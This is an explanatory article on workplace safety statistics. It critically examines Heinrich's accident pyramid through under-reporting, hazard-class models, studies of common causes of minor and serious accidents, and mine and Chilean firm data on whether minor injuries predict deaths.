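### What employers leave out

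Deaths at work are hard to hide, but a bruise may never reach the accident book. Suppose a factory has 100 minor injuries for each severe one, and its managers record 90% of the severe injuries and 30% of the minor ones. Their records will show

$$100 \times \frac{0.30}{0.90} \approx 33$$

minor injuries for each severe one. Under-reporting leaves a ratio unchanged only when it affects every layer equally.

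British employers must report certain injuries under regulations known as RIDDOR, but the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) estimates that they report only about half of the non-fatal injuries to employees that they should. The estimate comes from comparing employers' reports with the Labour Force Survey, which collects people's own accounts of their injuries. HSE also warns that reporting is better in some industries than in others. Research for HSE on how to correct the figures compared major injuries with those that kept people off work for more than three days. An earlier analysis had assumed that employers originally reported both to the same extent, but the new results appeared to contradict this. The researchers also found that another survey, which might have helped settle the question, missed many accidents.

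The effect on a published ratio can be large. According to Hansard, employers reported 209 deaths and 16,568 major injuries among employees in 1995–96, or 79 major injuries per death. HSE's ratio for the same year has 207 major injuries per death. If both sources meant the same thing by a major injury, employers reported fewer than 40% of them. That assumption is doubtful, because survey respondents may describe their injuries differently from a manager filling in a form.

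More recent figures show fairly well how reporting and definition each change the ratio for the same country and year. For 2024/25, HSE gives 124 deaths, 59,219 non-fatal injuries reported by employers, and an estimated 0.7 million injuries reported by workers in the survey. That is about 480 injuries per death using employers' reports and about 5,600 using the survey. Doubling the first ratio to allow for the half of reportable injuries that employers don't report brings it to about 960. Most of the remaining gap must come from injuries that employers don't have to report, chiefly those with a week or less off work.

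Surveys have their own errors, so researchers have also looked for injured people elsewhere. Davies, Kemp and Frostick, in *An investigation of reporting of workplace accidents under RIDDOR*, matched patients at the Royal Liverpool University Hospital with the cases that employers had reported to HSE. They followed up the patients to find out how much work they missed, and used this to determine which accidents employers should have reported. This is a good check because the sample doesn't depend on employers' reports or patients' memory of the past year. It doesn't cover the bottom of the pyramid, though, since people don't go to hospital after a near miss.

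The bottom is also where published ratios vary most. Rebbitt lists some that HSE worked out for different kinds of work. Construction had 64 non-injury events per injury, oil production had 25 and hospitals had 18, but finance had only 0.6. Office workers surely stumble unhurt more often than they hurt themselves, so the finance figure probably reflects what people bother to record. (Rebbitt's table also contains what looks like a misprint. It gives food manufacturing 48 non-injury events for six injuries, but a ratio of 24, which would require about 144.)

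Rebbitt also cites an American comparison by Manuele, who divided all recorded injuries and illnesses by those that led to lost workdays. The result varied across industries only from 1.38 to 2.70. Ratios look more alike across industries when a single set of rules defines both layers and the law requires employers to record them. But both layers would belong in Heinrich's top layer, so this comparison can't support his 29 or his 300.

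Some firms use a ratio to judge how honestly their staff report incidents. Rebbitt suggests comparing near-miss reports with injuries at different sites, or comparing the figures of similar contractors, to find places where people report badly. This works if the sites do similar work. Bird's figure of 600 near misses per major injury is a much less useful standard, because a site with 60 might have poor reporting or more dangerous work.

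### A ratio is an average over hazards

Even if everyone used the same definitions and reported everything, the ratio would still vary with the type of work. Confined spaces such as tanks, sewers and silos, where bad air can kill a person within minutes, are the clearest case. A 1991 study that Neil McManus cites in *Safety and Health in Confined Spaces* (1998) found only 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death, compared with 29 on a plain reading of Heinrich's ratio.

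A simple model explains how such different ratios arise. Sort the accidents and near misses at a workplace into hazard classes. In class $i$, let $n_i$ be the number of events in a year and $p_i$ the probability that any one of them has a severe outcome. The expected number of severe accidents, meaning the average over many such years, is

$$S = \sum_i n_i p_i.$$

If $m_i$ is the probability that an event in class $i$ causes a minor injury, the expected number of minor injuries is

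$$M = \sum_i n_i m_i.$$

A hypothetical site has two classes of incident. Class A covers slips and mishaps with hand tools, which are common and rarely serious. Class B covers incidents at height or with live electricity, which are rare and often serious.

| Hazard class | Events a year | Minor injuries | Severe injuries | Minor per severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: slips, hand tools | 3,000 | 270 (9%) | 0.3 (0.01%) | 900 |
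| B: heights, live electricity | 60 | 18 (30%) | 3 (5%) | 6 |
| Whole site | 3,060 | 288 | 3.3 | 87 |

The other 2,769 or so events hurt nobody, so the site as a whole has a respectable-looking pyramid of 1:87:839. But the 87 doesn't describe either class. It is an average of 900 and 6, weighted by each class's share of the severe injuries:

$$\frac{0.3}{3.3}\times 900 + \frac{3}{3.3}\times 6 \approx 87.$$

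The same two hazards could produce any ratio between 6 and 900, depending on the mix of work. In a 2011 book that Rebbitt cites, Paul Difford, a British writer on accident causation, similarly argued that no universal ratio would apply to a specific industry or company.

A manager also can't tell from a change in the ratio whether the site has become safer. If the site halves its class A events, it will have 153 minor injuries and 3.15 severe ones, a ratio of 49. If it instead takes on more roof work and doubles its class B events, it will have twice as many injuries of both kinds as in the first case, 306 minor and 6.3 severe, but the ratio will again be 49.

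This is a problem for Rebbitt's main proposal, that each company stop using Heinrich's or Bird's numbers, work out its own normal ratios and investigate when they move outside set limits. He thinks most companies with 500 or more employees have enough data for basic analysis. They may well have enough for ratios between the lower layers, such as damage incidents to minor injuries, but severe injuries are too rare to give a stable ratio. With an average of 3.3 a year, the invented site would have between one and seven in most years by chance alone, so its ratio could vary between about 288 and 41 even if the danger stayed the same.

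### When fewer minor injuries mean fewer severe ones

The model also gives a way to check the prevention claim, since each safety measure changes particular terms in the two sums. For the same invented site:

| Measure | Change in minor injuries | Change in severe injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Halve class A events | −47% | −4.5% |
| Halve class B events | −3% | −45% |
| Halve the events in both classes | −50% | −50% |
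| Gloves that halve the chance of a minor injury in class A | −47% | none |
| Harnesses and cut-outs that lower the chance of a severe injury in class B from 5% to 1% | none, or a slight rise | −73% |

The prevention claim holds exactly in the third row. It also holds when a workplace has only one hazard class, as with the Open University's trip hazard, where half as many stumbles should mean half as many broken limbs. In both situations the probabilities $m_i$ and $p_i$ have to stay the same. (The claim would also hold if every class had the same ratio of minor to severe injuries, but the gap between slips and confined spaces makes that unlikely at most workplaces.)

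In the fourth row, the probabilities change. The gloves turn some cuts into non-injuries, which is worth doing, but they don't prevent any class A event, so the rare slip that breaks someone's skull is as likely as before. A bonus for low injury figures could have the same effect on the recorded figures, without making anyone safer, if it persuaded workers to hide half their class A injuries. In the last row, the harnesses save lives without reducing the number of falls. Some of the people they catch will have bruises, so the count of minor injuries may go up.

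Real safety programmes are unlikely to reduce every class equally. A manager who has to lower the total number of injuries will naturally start with class A, which accounts for 94% of the minor ones. Rebbitt writes that concentrating on frequent, mild incidents conflicts with a risk-based approach, which would put the hazards with the worst consequences first. In the model, that approach means ranking the classes by $n_i p_i$. Class B then comes first, with 3 against 0.3, although it makes up only 2% of all events.

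Eliminating class B would prevent 91% of the severe injuries but only 18 of the 288 minor ones. An annual count of 288 varies by about 17 in either direction through chance, so the manager might not notice the site's biggest available safety improvement from the minor injury count.

All of this assumes that someone knows the probabilities, which a single site usually can't learn from its own records. Class A would produce no severe injuries in about three years out of four. After one such year of 3,000 events, the true probability could still be as high as 0.1% at the usual 95% level of confidence, ten times the figure in the example. At 0.1%, class A would cause three severe injuries a year, as many as class B. The site would have to wait decades for a good estimate, pool its data with other companies, or judge from the hazard itself how severe an injury could be, as Manuele does in his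 exception for events with a high energy source.

A drawing of the pyramid shows none of this. The two classes in the example may have no causes in common, yet their combined accidents form a pyramid because mild outcomes are more common than severe ones in almost any large collection of accidents. A household's purchases also form a pyramid, with one car, a few dozen items of clothing and several hundred groceries, but buying fewer groceries would not remove the need for a car.

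Minor and serious injuries can share causes even where their ratio is far from Heinrich's. Accidents in confined spaces cause only 1.2 minor injuries per serious injury or death, so his ratio is wrong there by a factor of more than 20. The same bad air could still cause many of both, making one worker dizzy and killing another who stayed a few minutes longer. Ventilating the tank would then protect both workers, as the prevention claim requires.

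## Do minor and serious accidents have the same causes?

In the 1931 edition of his book, Heinrich used a chart to support the claim that minor and serious accidents have the same causes. He had sorted 50,000 accidents under causes such as faulty instruction, inattention and poor discipline, and each cause accounted for a similar share of major injuries, minor injuries and accidents without injury. Wright tested the claim in a doctoral thesis, *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (2002), and notes that Heinrich apparently assigned a single cause to each accident himself. Heinrich left the chart out of the later editions without explaining why.

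Petersen and Roos argued the opposite in the fifth edition. They pointed out that handling materials accounted for 25% of temporary total disabilities but only 6% of deaths and permanent total disabilities. Electricity accounted for 13% of the deaths and permanent total disabilities but a negligible share of the less severe injuries.

These figures are good evidence that the worst injuries come from a different mix of hazards, but weaker evidence about causes. A worker can touch a live wire because nobody isolated the circuit, because the wiring diagram was wrong or because the job was running late. To test the common-cause claim, researchers have to compare the reasons behind fatal and non-fatal shocks.

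### How researchers compare causes

The usual method is to collect reports of incidents that ended differently, code the causes of each incident from a fixed list, and compare the share of each cause at each level of severity. If training problems make up 10% of the causes of injuries and 10% of the causes of near misses, the claim holds for training. A chi-square test then checks whether any difference is larger than chance would normally produce. Wright used this version:

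$$\chi^2 = \frac{\sum_i n_i (p_i - \bar{p})^2}{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of causes coded at severity level $i$, $p_i$ is the share of one cause at that level, and $\bar{p}$ is its share overall. The result is zero if the shares are equal and grows as they diverge.

Companies investigate serious accidents more thoroughly than minor ones, and a formal inquiry will usually find more causes than a short interview, even when there are equally many to find. Wright therefore compares the share of causes that are of each kind, rather than the number of causes per incident. But this corrects for the difference only if a longer inquiry finds more of every kind of cause in the same proportion. A longer inquiry probably finds more of the remote causes in particular, such as poor training, because an investigator in a hurry is likely to stop at the person who made the mistake.

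Hindsight adds another bias. A coder who knows that a worker died may classify as an error a decision that would have looked ordinary if the worker had been unhurt. Coders' ideas about how accidents happen also affect which causes they find. According to Bracco and Ivaldi, people who picture an accident as a row of falling dominoes look for a single chain of events and can miss causes that acted at the same time.

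The result also depends on how broad the codes are. Almost any two groups of accidents will look alike under a code like "human error", but hardly any will under "wet floor by the loading bay". Loud (2016), a safety consultant, calls the relationship between minor injuries and major incidents "tenuous at best", but agrees with Petersen that incidents are symptoms of weaknesses in the management system. These views are compatible because they concern different levels of cause. Bad management may lie behind both a sprained ankle and an explosion, but investigating the sprain won't necessarily reveal the specific fault, such as a failing valve, that could cause the explosion.

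### Fatal accidents in Finland

Salminen and colleagues (1992), in *Fatal and non-fatal occupational accidents*, compared 20 fatal accidents with 79 other serious accidents in southern Finland. They analysed the accidents on site, which should give better information than reports written by others. According to Wright, they assigned each accident an average of 12 factors from a list of 14, and two independent raters agreed 79% of the time.

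They concluded that their results supported Petersen more than Heinrich. Work habits made up 17% of the factors in the non-fatal accidents and 11% in the fatal ones, while organisational factors made up 7% and 11% respectively. Tools, technical shortcomings and the workspace had almost the same share in both groups.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was an odd choice because it suits quantities with a natural order, such as ages or wages. The 14 factors have no such order, so the result can depend on how the researchers list them. However, a chi-square test on the rounded percentages that Wright reproduces gives a statistic of about 35, and anything above 22 would be significant at the 5% level. The difference is therefore probably real, though this calculation treats every factor as a separate observation even though each accident supplied about a dozen.

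The study still can't settle the common-cause claim. All 99 cases counted as serious, some because a serious accident had obviously been possible, so there were no ordinary minor injuries to compare with the serious cases. The fatal accidents also differed from the others in type, which alone could explain why their factors differed.

At the invented site in the previous section, for example, minor and severe injuries came mostly from different hazards, so a researcher who pooled all the site's accidents would find very different causes for the two. This would be true even if a missing guardrail caused every fall from height, whether the fall ended in a bruise or a death.

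### Near misses and injuries on a British railway

Wright collected 240 incidents from a single UK railway company, of which 17 had killed or injured someone, 25 had caused only damage and 198 were near misses. She left out incidents involving vandalism or trespass.

Her reports came from three sources. In formal inquiries, a panel questioned witnesses and looked for underlying causes. In investigations of signals passed at danger (SPADs), a manager usually interviewed the driver who had passed the red signal. The remaining reports came from CIRAS, a confidential system she helped develop, through which railway staff could volunteer information about near misses.

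She found 750 causes and coded them with 21 codes in four groups. The averages in her thesis give these shares:

| Group of causes | Death or injury | Damage only | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical: equipment | 5% | 7% | 14% |
| Proximal: errors and rule-breaking by front-line staff | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| Intermediate: training, maintenance, communication with managers | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Distal: procedures, design, staffing, culture | 24% | 27% | 25% |

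None of the four groups differed significantly between severity levels. Three of the 21 individual codes did: training, procedures and knowledge-based errors (mistakes people make when they don't know how to handle a situation). All three were more common in injuries than in near misses. Wright took these results as qualified support for the common-cause claim.

"Qualified" is the right word, because Wright's statistics made it fairly easy for the claim to pass. She divided the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests in each set, a common way to avoid finding differences by chance when running many tests. This also makes real differences easier to miss, which favored the claim because it said there were no differences. At the usual 5% threshold, the technical and intermediate groups would also have differed significantly, and so would a fourth code, rule violations.

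The small number of injuries also made real differences hard to detect. Suppose one kind of front-line error made up 10% of the causes of near misses and damage but 20% of the causes of injuries. With Wright's numbers, this would give a chi-square of about 7.1, below her threshold of about 10.2 for front-line errors, so the twofold difference would count as no difference.

However, some of the differences she did find may come from how the incidents were investigated. All 17 cases of death or injury went to a formal inquiry, but only 11 of the 198 near misses did. An inquiry panel is more likely than a single manager to discover that nobody had trained the driver for the situation. Drivers also had a reason to say little in SPAD investigations, since they lost their driving duties after three such incidents. But the depth of investigation can't explain everything, because about a quarter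 of the causes at every level were distal, and distal causes are among the hardest to uncover.

Wright coded the reports herself, knowing how the incidents had ended. In a check on 14 incidents, two other raters agreed on 29 of 37 codes (78%). That is respectable for this kind of work, but a coder's expectations could still have influenced the comparison.

Her results count against Heinrich's stronger wording, that the main causes of minor and major accidents are "identical" on average, but they are compatible with a large overlap. Her setting also made overlap more likely, because most of the incidents concerned driving and signalling trains, where even a small mistake can put a train in danger of a collision. If she had included passengers' slips on station stairs, the near misses and minor injuries would probably have looked much less like the fatal accidents.

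### Causes and ratios

Wright thinks much of the earlier debate missed the point because people on both sides tested something other than causes. In *Near Miss Versus Accident Causation in the UK Rail Industry* (2005), she and Tjerk van der Schaaf define the claim narrowly as the idea that near misses and accidents have the same causal patterns. On this definition, a ratio other than 1:29:300 doesn't refute the claim.

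In her example, a train may hit a car at a level crossing because the car's driver tried to cross ahead of it or because the warning lights failed. The number of deaths then depends on factors such as the train's speed, weight and number of passengers. The same causes can therefore produce different ratios, as with the two roofing crews in the first section.

One study Wright criticises is *Accidents and fatal accidents*, by Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998), which covers construction and manufacturing in Finland. They found that the fatality rate in construction rose when building activity fell, and took this as evidence that different types of accident have different causes. She objects that they had data on employment, production and accident rates, but none on why any accident happened.

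Some supporters of the claim made a similar mistake. Lozada-Larsen and Laughery (1987) compared 408 major injuries with 6,435 minor ones at a Shell site in Texas. For example, 29% of the major injuries and 28% of the minor ones happened while people were assembling or dismantling equipment. They concluded that minor and major injuries had the same causes, but Wright points out that assembling equipment is an activity rather than a cause. People get hurt because of how they do it, or because of the procedures and conditions around it.

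Wright goes too far, however, when she writes that causes have no bearing on ratios and vice versa. If minor and severe accidents had the same causes in the same proportions, and the odds of a severe outcome stayed constant, then removing any cause would reduce both by the same percentage. Petersen and Roos reported that over 40 years the American injury frequency rate fell by 80%, while the rate of deaths and permanent total disabilities fell by 67%. Relative to injuries in general, the gravest cases became

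$$\frac{1-0.67}{1-0.80} = 1.65$$

times as common. Wright reads the two falls as a sign that frequency and severity are related, which is reasonable. But the gap between them still needs an explanation. The causes may have differed, the odds of a severe outcome may have risen, or employers may have changed what they reported. Ratios can't decide between these explanations, although they can show that the simplest version of the common-cause claim doesn't fit.

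Why an accident happens and how severe it is aren't always as separate as they were at the level crossing. A forklift driver who goes too fast is more likely to hit someone and more likely to kill anyone they hit. A cause like speed will therefore be more common in severe accidents than in minor ones, even when they all involve the same forklift.

### Comparisons within one hazard

A fairer test compares incidents that share a source of danger. In *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007) compared accidents and near misses involving signals passed at danger (SPADs) on Dutch railways, and found the same patterns of causes in both. One would expect similar causes, because the outcome of a SPAD depends heavily on where it happens. A driver who misses a red signal may meet another train at one junction but find the track empty at the next.

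The Netherlands also has an unusually large collection of coded accidents. *Which management system failures are responsible for occupational accidents* (2010) describes how the Dutch labour ministry had around 9,000 Labour Inspectorate investigations analysed and turned into scenarios covering the full range of occupational accidents. The project produced 36 models. The resulting database, Storybuilder, held about 17,000 accidents from 1998 to 2009, according to RIVM (2012), the Dutch institute for public health and the environment.

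In 2015, Linda Bellamy used the Dutch data to compare fatal with non-fatal accidents, and major industrial accidents with ordinary occupational ones. She concluded that smaller accidents can help companies deal with larger ones, provided both involve the same type of hazard. On this view, an injury from a small chemical leak can reveal something about the causes of a large leak, but an injury on the stairs of the same plant can't be expected to.

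Her conclusion closely matches the hazard-class model, and the database is large enough to study one hazard at a time. But it contains only serious accidents that the inspectorate investigated, so the lower layers of Heinrich's triangle are missing. Researchers can use it to compare fatal accidents with serious non-fatal ones, but not to compare either with near misses.

Air traffic incidents in which nobody was injured provide another test. Liang Cheng, Arnaldo Valdés and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of Common Causes between Air Traffic Serious and Major Incidents*, studied 87 reports of commercial aircraft that came closer to each other in Spanish airspace than the rules allow. Fourteen were classified as "serious" incidents and 73 as "major", which is the milder category in this classification.

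The study distinguished causes from the failures through which they acted. Some causes led to both serious and major incidents through the same failure. For instance, controllers sometimes missed an error when a pilot repeated an instruction back to them, and the resulting breakdown in communication could lead to either kind of incident. Blocked communication also contributed to both kinds, but through different failures. In serious incidents the failure was in the exchange between pilot and controller, and in major incidents it was in the communication equipment.

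This distinction is useful because it shows how two incidents can have the same cause and still need different remedies. The method behind it is less convincing. For each cause, the researchers calculated its mutual information with the incidents in each category, a measure of how much the presence of the cause reveals about the incident:

$$I(Z,Y)=\sum_{z,y} P(z,y)\log\frac{P(z,y)}{P(z)P(y)}$$

They then combined the two sets of figures with an operation called convolution and added up the results. The sum of a convolution always equals the product of the sums of its two inputs, so each cause's final score is its score for serious incidents multiplied by its score for major ones. A cause can therefore score close to zero just because it is weakly linked to one category, so the evidence that some causes act through different failures has to come from the researchers' map of causes and failures.

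They also assumed that Heinrich's theory was true, and took it to mean that any cause of severe incidents should also appear in milder ones. When some causes appeared only in the serious incidents, they attributed this to the limits of the sample and expected these causes to appear in major incidents if the data included other flights, such as military ones. They may be right, but with this approach no result could have counted against the theory.

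In *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses*, Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020) restate the claim by asking whether similar networks of factors contribute to near misses and to accidents. This is a more demanding test than comparing how often each factor occurs. Fatigue could be involved in 20% of both near misses and accidents, and poor equipment in 30% of both, but the two might occur together only in the accidents. Comparing the percentages would show no difference, even though the combination was what made the accidents so bad.

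### Sorting incidents by how bad they could have been

The safety scientist Andrew Hale found that almost all lost-time injuries at a Dutch chemical plant happened away from the chemical process, for instance while people were walking or using the stairs. Wright recounts that Hale proposed a separate pyramid for each type of event, and expected only the potentially serious near misses to share causes with serious accidents. Nobody had tested his version of the pyramid when Wright finished her thesis in 2002.

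The closest thing to a test that she found was a study of blood transfusion. Kaplan, Battles and Mercer (1998) analysed 371 reports from a confidential system for reporting errors in collecting and transfusing blood. They rated actual events by the harm they did and near misses by the harm they could have done. The causes of near misses and actual events didn't differ significantly at the two higher levels of harm (death or serious harm, and minor injury), but they did at the lowest level, no ill effects.

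This is the pattern Hale predicted, but the evidence is modest. The published data distinguish only technical, human and organisational causes, and such broad categories could hide important differences. The researchers also required a significance level of 0.001, which is hard to reach with few cases. If the higher levels contained far fewer events than the lowest, the differences between their causes could have been just as large without being significant.

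In a 2011 study of serious injuries and fatalities, the consultancies BST and Mercer ORC found that only about a fifth of recordable injuries had the potential to be serious. At that proportion, the firm in the first section, with 15 recordable injuries and a rate of 3.0, would have about three potentially serious injuries and 12 others. Preventing all 12 of the others would lower its rate to an excellent 0.6 without reducing its workers' risk of death.

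The finding is about severity and doesn't show whether the three and the twelve have different causes. The figure of a fifth also depends on who rates the incidents. CIRAS asked railway staff to rate how badly each incident they reported could have ended, and they judged that a third could have killed someone. Wright suspects that some staff gave high ratings so that people would take their reports seriously, and that others imagined everything going wrong at once. A rating scale for CIRAS's administrators was also unreliable.

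Even a correct rating can leave out useful information. Railway staff record a SPAD as having no potential for damage if the track layout keeps other trains out of the way, but the same driver could make the same mistake the next day at a busier junction. A safety manager who wants to learn about causes should therefore ask how badly this kind of event can end at any location, because the low potential for damage at one location may be luck.

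One way to make the rating less subjective is to look at the energy involved. Matthew Hallowell and colleagues, who study construction safety, have examined the amount of energy as a predictor of how severe an injury will be. For a fall, the energy is easy to calculate:

$$E = mgh$$

where $m$ is the person's mass, $g$ is 9.8 m/s² and $h$ is the height. An 80 kg worker who misses a 20 cm step falls with about 160 joules. The same worker who missteps at the edge of a six-metre roof falls with about 4,700 joules, 30 times as much. Nobody has to wait for a death to see that the roof belongs in a different hazard class, and a near miss there deserves attention even if the worker only wobbled.

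Manuele's exception for accidents with a high energy source rests on the same intuition. But energy measures how much harm an event could do, not why it happened or how often it will happen again. The worker may have misstepped on the stairs and on the roof for the same reason, such as poor lighting. Energy is also a poor guide to hazards like toxic gas, which can kill without any impact or heat.

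There is reasonable evidence that minor and serious accidents in the same hazard class share many causes. The Dutch SPAD study found this directly, Bellamy's work supports it for accidents serious enough to investigate, and Wright's results are compatible with it. The worst injuries clearly come from a different mix of hazards than minor ones, so the immediate causes of a company's deaths will often differ from those of its minor injuries as a whole. It is much less certain whether the deeper causes also differ. None of these studies did everything needed to find out, which would mean investigating minor and serious events equally thoroughly, hiding the outcome from the people who code them, and comparing the causes within each hazard and then between hazards.

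## Do minor injury rates predict deaths? The statistical studies

Researchers can test whether minor injuries predict deaths without knowing why any accident happened. They need counts of both for many workplaces, companies or years to see whether they rise and fall together.

The weak version of the claim is that a mine with twice as many minor injuries as another has a higher risk of a death. The strong version, which would follow from a fixed ratio of minor injuries to deaths, is that its risk is exactly twice as high. Large workplace studies mostly support the weak version, although the link is often slight, and nearly all the evidence counts against the strong one.

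### Why one company has too few deaths

Take a hypothetical firm of 1,000 people whose risk of dying at work is 4 in 100,000 a year, close to the American average. It can expect 0.04 deaths a year, or 0.4 in a decade. If deaths occur independently and at a steady rate, they follow the Poisson distribution, in which the probability of $k$ deaths is

$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

where $\lambda$ is the expected number. So the firm has a chance of $e^{-0.4} \approx 0.67$ of getting through ten years without a death. If it were half as dangerous, the chance would be $e^{-0.2} \approx 0.82$. Ten years without a death is the most likely result in both cases, so it reveals very little about how dangerous the firm is.

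Suppose the firm halves its minor injuries and wants to know whether its risk of death has halved too. It would need about 46 expected deaths before the change and 23 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a halved risk at the usual 5% significance level. That would take this firm more than 1,100 years before the change and as many after. A company with 100,000 employees and the same risk would need 11 or 12 years before and as many after, and much else would change in that time.

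In the Chilean project report *Evaluación de la Incidencia de accidentes e incidentes en accidentes graves*, Marshall (2015) rejected tests on single firms for similar reasons. Deaths are too rare, and accident rates change so gradually that each firm would need many years of reliable data.

Minor injuries are more common, but one firm's rate still varies a lot by chance. The firm in the first section had 500 employees, 15 recordable injuries and a recordable rate of 3.0. If nothing about its safety changed, it would have between 8 and 23 injuries, a rate of 1.6 to 4.6, in about 19 years out of 20. A board that paid a bonus because the rate fell from 4 to 2 might be rewarding a change that happened by chance. To measure a rate of 3.0 to within 0.1, the firm would need about 3,500 injuries, which would take 230 million hours of work, or a year's work by 115,000 people.

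In 2021, Matthew Hallowell and colleagues, the construction researchers who also study energy as a predictor of severity, concluded that the recordable rate is mostly random variation. They found that using it to compare companies, projects or teams is statistically invalid in nearly every practical situation. They also found no visible link between the rate and deaths.

The first conclusion is a strong objection to the way companies use the rate. The failure to find a link to deaths is weaker evidence against Heinrich's law, because random variation can hide a real link. In a hypothetical large group of 500-person firms, half have a true recordable rate of 2 and half have a true rate of 4. The second half are also exactly twice as likely to have a death, as the strong version of the law requires, and the average is 0.02 deaths per firm per year. The correlation between a firm's injuries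 and its deaths in any one year would be only about 0.04, where 1 is a perfect match. A researcher would need data on more than 5,000 such firms to have a good chance of detecting it, and a manager with one firm couldn't use the link even if the law were true.

### American mines

The best data come from mines, because US law makes mine operators report hours worked, injuries and certain dangerous events that hurt nobody. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle*, used these reports to follow 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012. 98% of the mines had no deaths. The other 574 had 668 mine-years with at least one death (a mine-year is one mine observed for one year).

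The researchers examined whether a mine's incidents in one year predicted a death there the next year. Mines averaged 5.48 injuries with lost or restricted workdays in the year before a year with a death, compared with 0.53 before other years. This tenfold difference is mostly due to size, since large mines have more injuries and more deaths. Per 200,000 hours worked, the average was still about twice as high before a year with a death, at 3.62 compared with 1.70.

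To separate the effects, they used logistic regression. Their fullest model had this form:

$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = b_0 + \sum_j b_j x_{j,t-1} + c \log h_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of at least one death at a mine in year $t$, $x_{j,t-1}$ is the number of incidents of type $j$ in the previous year, and $h_t$ is hours worked. The odds ratio for incidents of type $j$ is $e^{b_j}$. An odds ratio of 1.10 means each extra incident of that type is associated with 10% higher odds of a death. Deaths are so rare that the odds and the probability are nearly the same.

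A follow-up study, *Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020), covered 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017, with 413 fatal mine-years. The table gives the odds ratios from both studies.

| Incident in the previous year | 2018, no controls | 2018, controlling for hours and the other types | 2020, controlling for hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 | 1.13 (not significant) |
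| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.02 |
| Injury with medical treatment only | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.04 |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

Most of the apparent effect disappears once the researchers control for hours worked. In the 2018 model, doubling those hours multiplied the odds of a death by about 1.7, far more than one additional injury of any type did.

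The remaining effects are small. In the 2020 data, an average mine had roughly a 0.23% chance of a death in any given year. If each extra injury with lost days has an odds ratio of 1.02, ten of them would raise that chance to about 0.28%. Ten would also be a very large number for the average mine, which had the equivalent of only about 18 full-time employees.

The two studies disagree about which types of injury predict deaths. Yorio and colleagues attribute this to the different years and samples, and think it casts doubt on a systematic relationship. Part of the difference probably comes from the models. The 2018 study included all four types of incident in one equation, so injuries with lost days counted only if they improved the prediction beyond what the other three provided. The 2020 study used a separate equation for each type. An injury type that mostly duplicates the information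 in another can easily be significant alone but not when both are in the same equation. The studies also share seven years of data, so their agreement on near misses is not fully independent confirmation.

Yorio and Moore also tested whether the effects form a triangle, with the gravest injuries the strongest predictors of deaths and near misses the weakest. The gravest injuries and near misses fit this pattern, but injuries that needed only medical treatment predicted deaths better than those that kept a miner off work. They then measured severity by lost days. After controlling for hours worked, mines with 1 to 16 lost or restricted days in a year were no more likely to have a death the next year than mines with none. The odds of a death were 1.75 times as high for mines with 17 to 100 days as for mines with none, and 2.69 times as high for mines with more than 100.

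This looks much more like a triangle, but the researchers chose the groups after trying various cut-offs on the same data, and kept those where the effect changed noticeably. Choosing groups this way makes a neat pattern more likely even if the real one is untidy. The result also gives little support for counting scratches and bruises to predict deaths, because the mildest group of lost-time injuries had no predictive value and the data didn't include first-aid cases.

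Their estimate that about 83 near misses equal one permanently disabling injury is a mistake. They seem to have divided 6.63 by 0.08, as if the effects added up. In a logistic model they multiply, so 83 near misses at 1.08 each would raise the odds almost 600-fold. The number that matches one disabling injury is

$$\frac{\ln 6.63}{\ln 1.08} \approx 25.$$

With the controlled figures, it is about 16. Neither number measures how often the incidents happen, so neither could confirm Heinrich's 300.

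Fatal mines had almost seven times the rate of near misses in the year before the death, the largest contrast among the four types in the table after allowing for hours. Mines only have to report serious near misses, such as unplanned roof falls, explosions and hoist failures. About 75% of the 22,140 near misses were falls of rock from the roof or working face, which could have killed a miner standing underneath. The result therefore supports counting near misses that could have been severe, but it isn't evidence about near misses in general.

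It may also reflect the type of mine more than what happened there. The sample ranged from coal mines to sand and gravel pits, which made up 46% of it, and neither study's models controlled for mine type. Suppose underground mines have three roof falls a year and a 2% risk of a death, while gravel pits have no roof falls and a 0.2% risk. Roof falls would then predict a tenfold difference in risk, even if the number of falls didn't help an inspector tell which underground mines were more dangerous.

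Yorio and Moore conclude that mines that reduce their minor incidents can expect fewer deaths, though by an unknown proportion. This goes beyond their evidence, because they compared mines that had more incidents with mines that had fewer, and did not examine what happened when a mine deliberately cut its incidents.

### Companies in Chile

Marshall, Hirmas and Singer (2018), in *Heinrich's pyramid and occupational safety*, tested something close to the strong version. Their data covered more than 50,000 Chilean firms over 28 months. The data came from the Asociación Chilena de Seguridad, which insures firms against work accidents and financed the project.

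They modelled accidents as two random processes. The first determines how many accidents a firm has, using a Poisson distribution whose rate varies between firms according to a gamma distribution. The second sorts those accidents into minor, serious and fatal, using a multinomial distribution whose proportions vary between firms according to a Dirichlet distribution. They could then check whether firms with low accident rates had the same mix of severity as firms with high ones. If so, deaths would be proportional to accidents, as the pyramid implies.

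Marshall reports that the pyramid did not quite hold, since firms with fewer accidents had a larger share of fatal ones in every economic sector, with 99% certainty in almost all of them. But Marshall and colleagues found the deviation so small that they consider the pyramid valid for practical purposes, and minor accidents useful for forecasting a firm's safety.

This is less contradictory than it sounds. Suppose one firm has half the accident rate of another, but the share of its accidents that are fatal is 7% higher (an invented figure). Its death rate would then be 46% lower instead of 50%. With 50,000 firms, a statistical test can detect a difference like that with great confidence, though few managers would care about it.

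The method may also make the departure look smaller than it is. Few firms have enough accidents to reveal their own mix of severity, so the model fills the gap with the average for all firms. In a model of this kind, the usual estimate of the fatal share for a firm with $n$ accidents and $d$ deaths is

$$\frac{a_f + d}{a + n}$$

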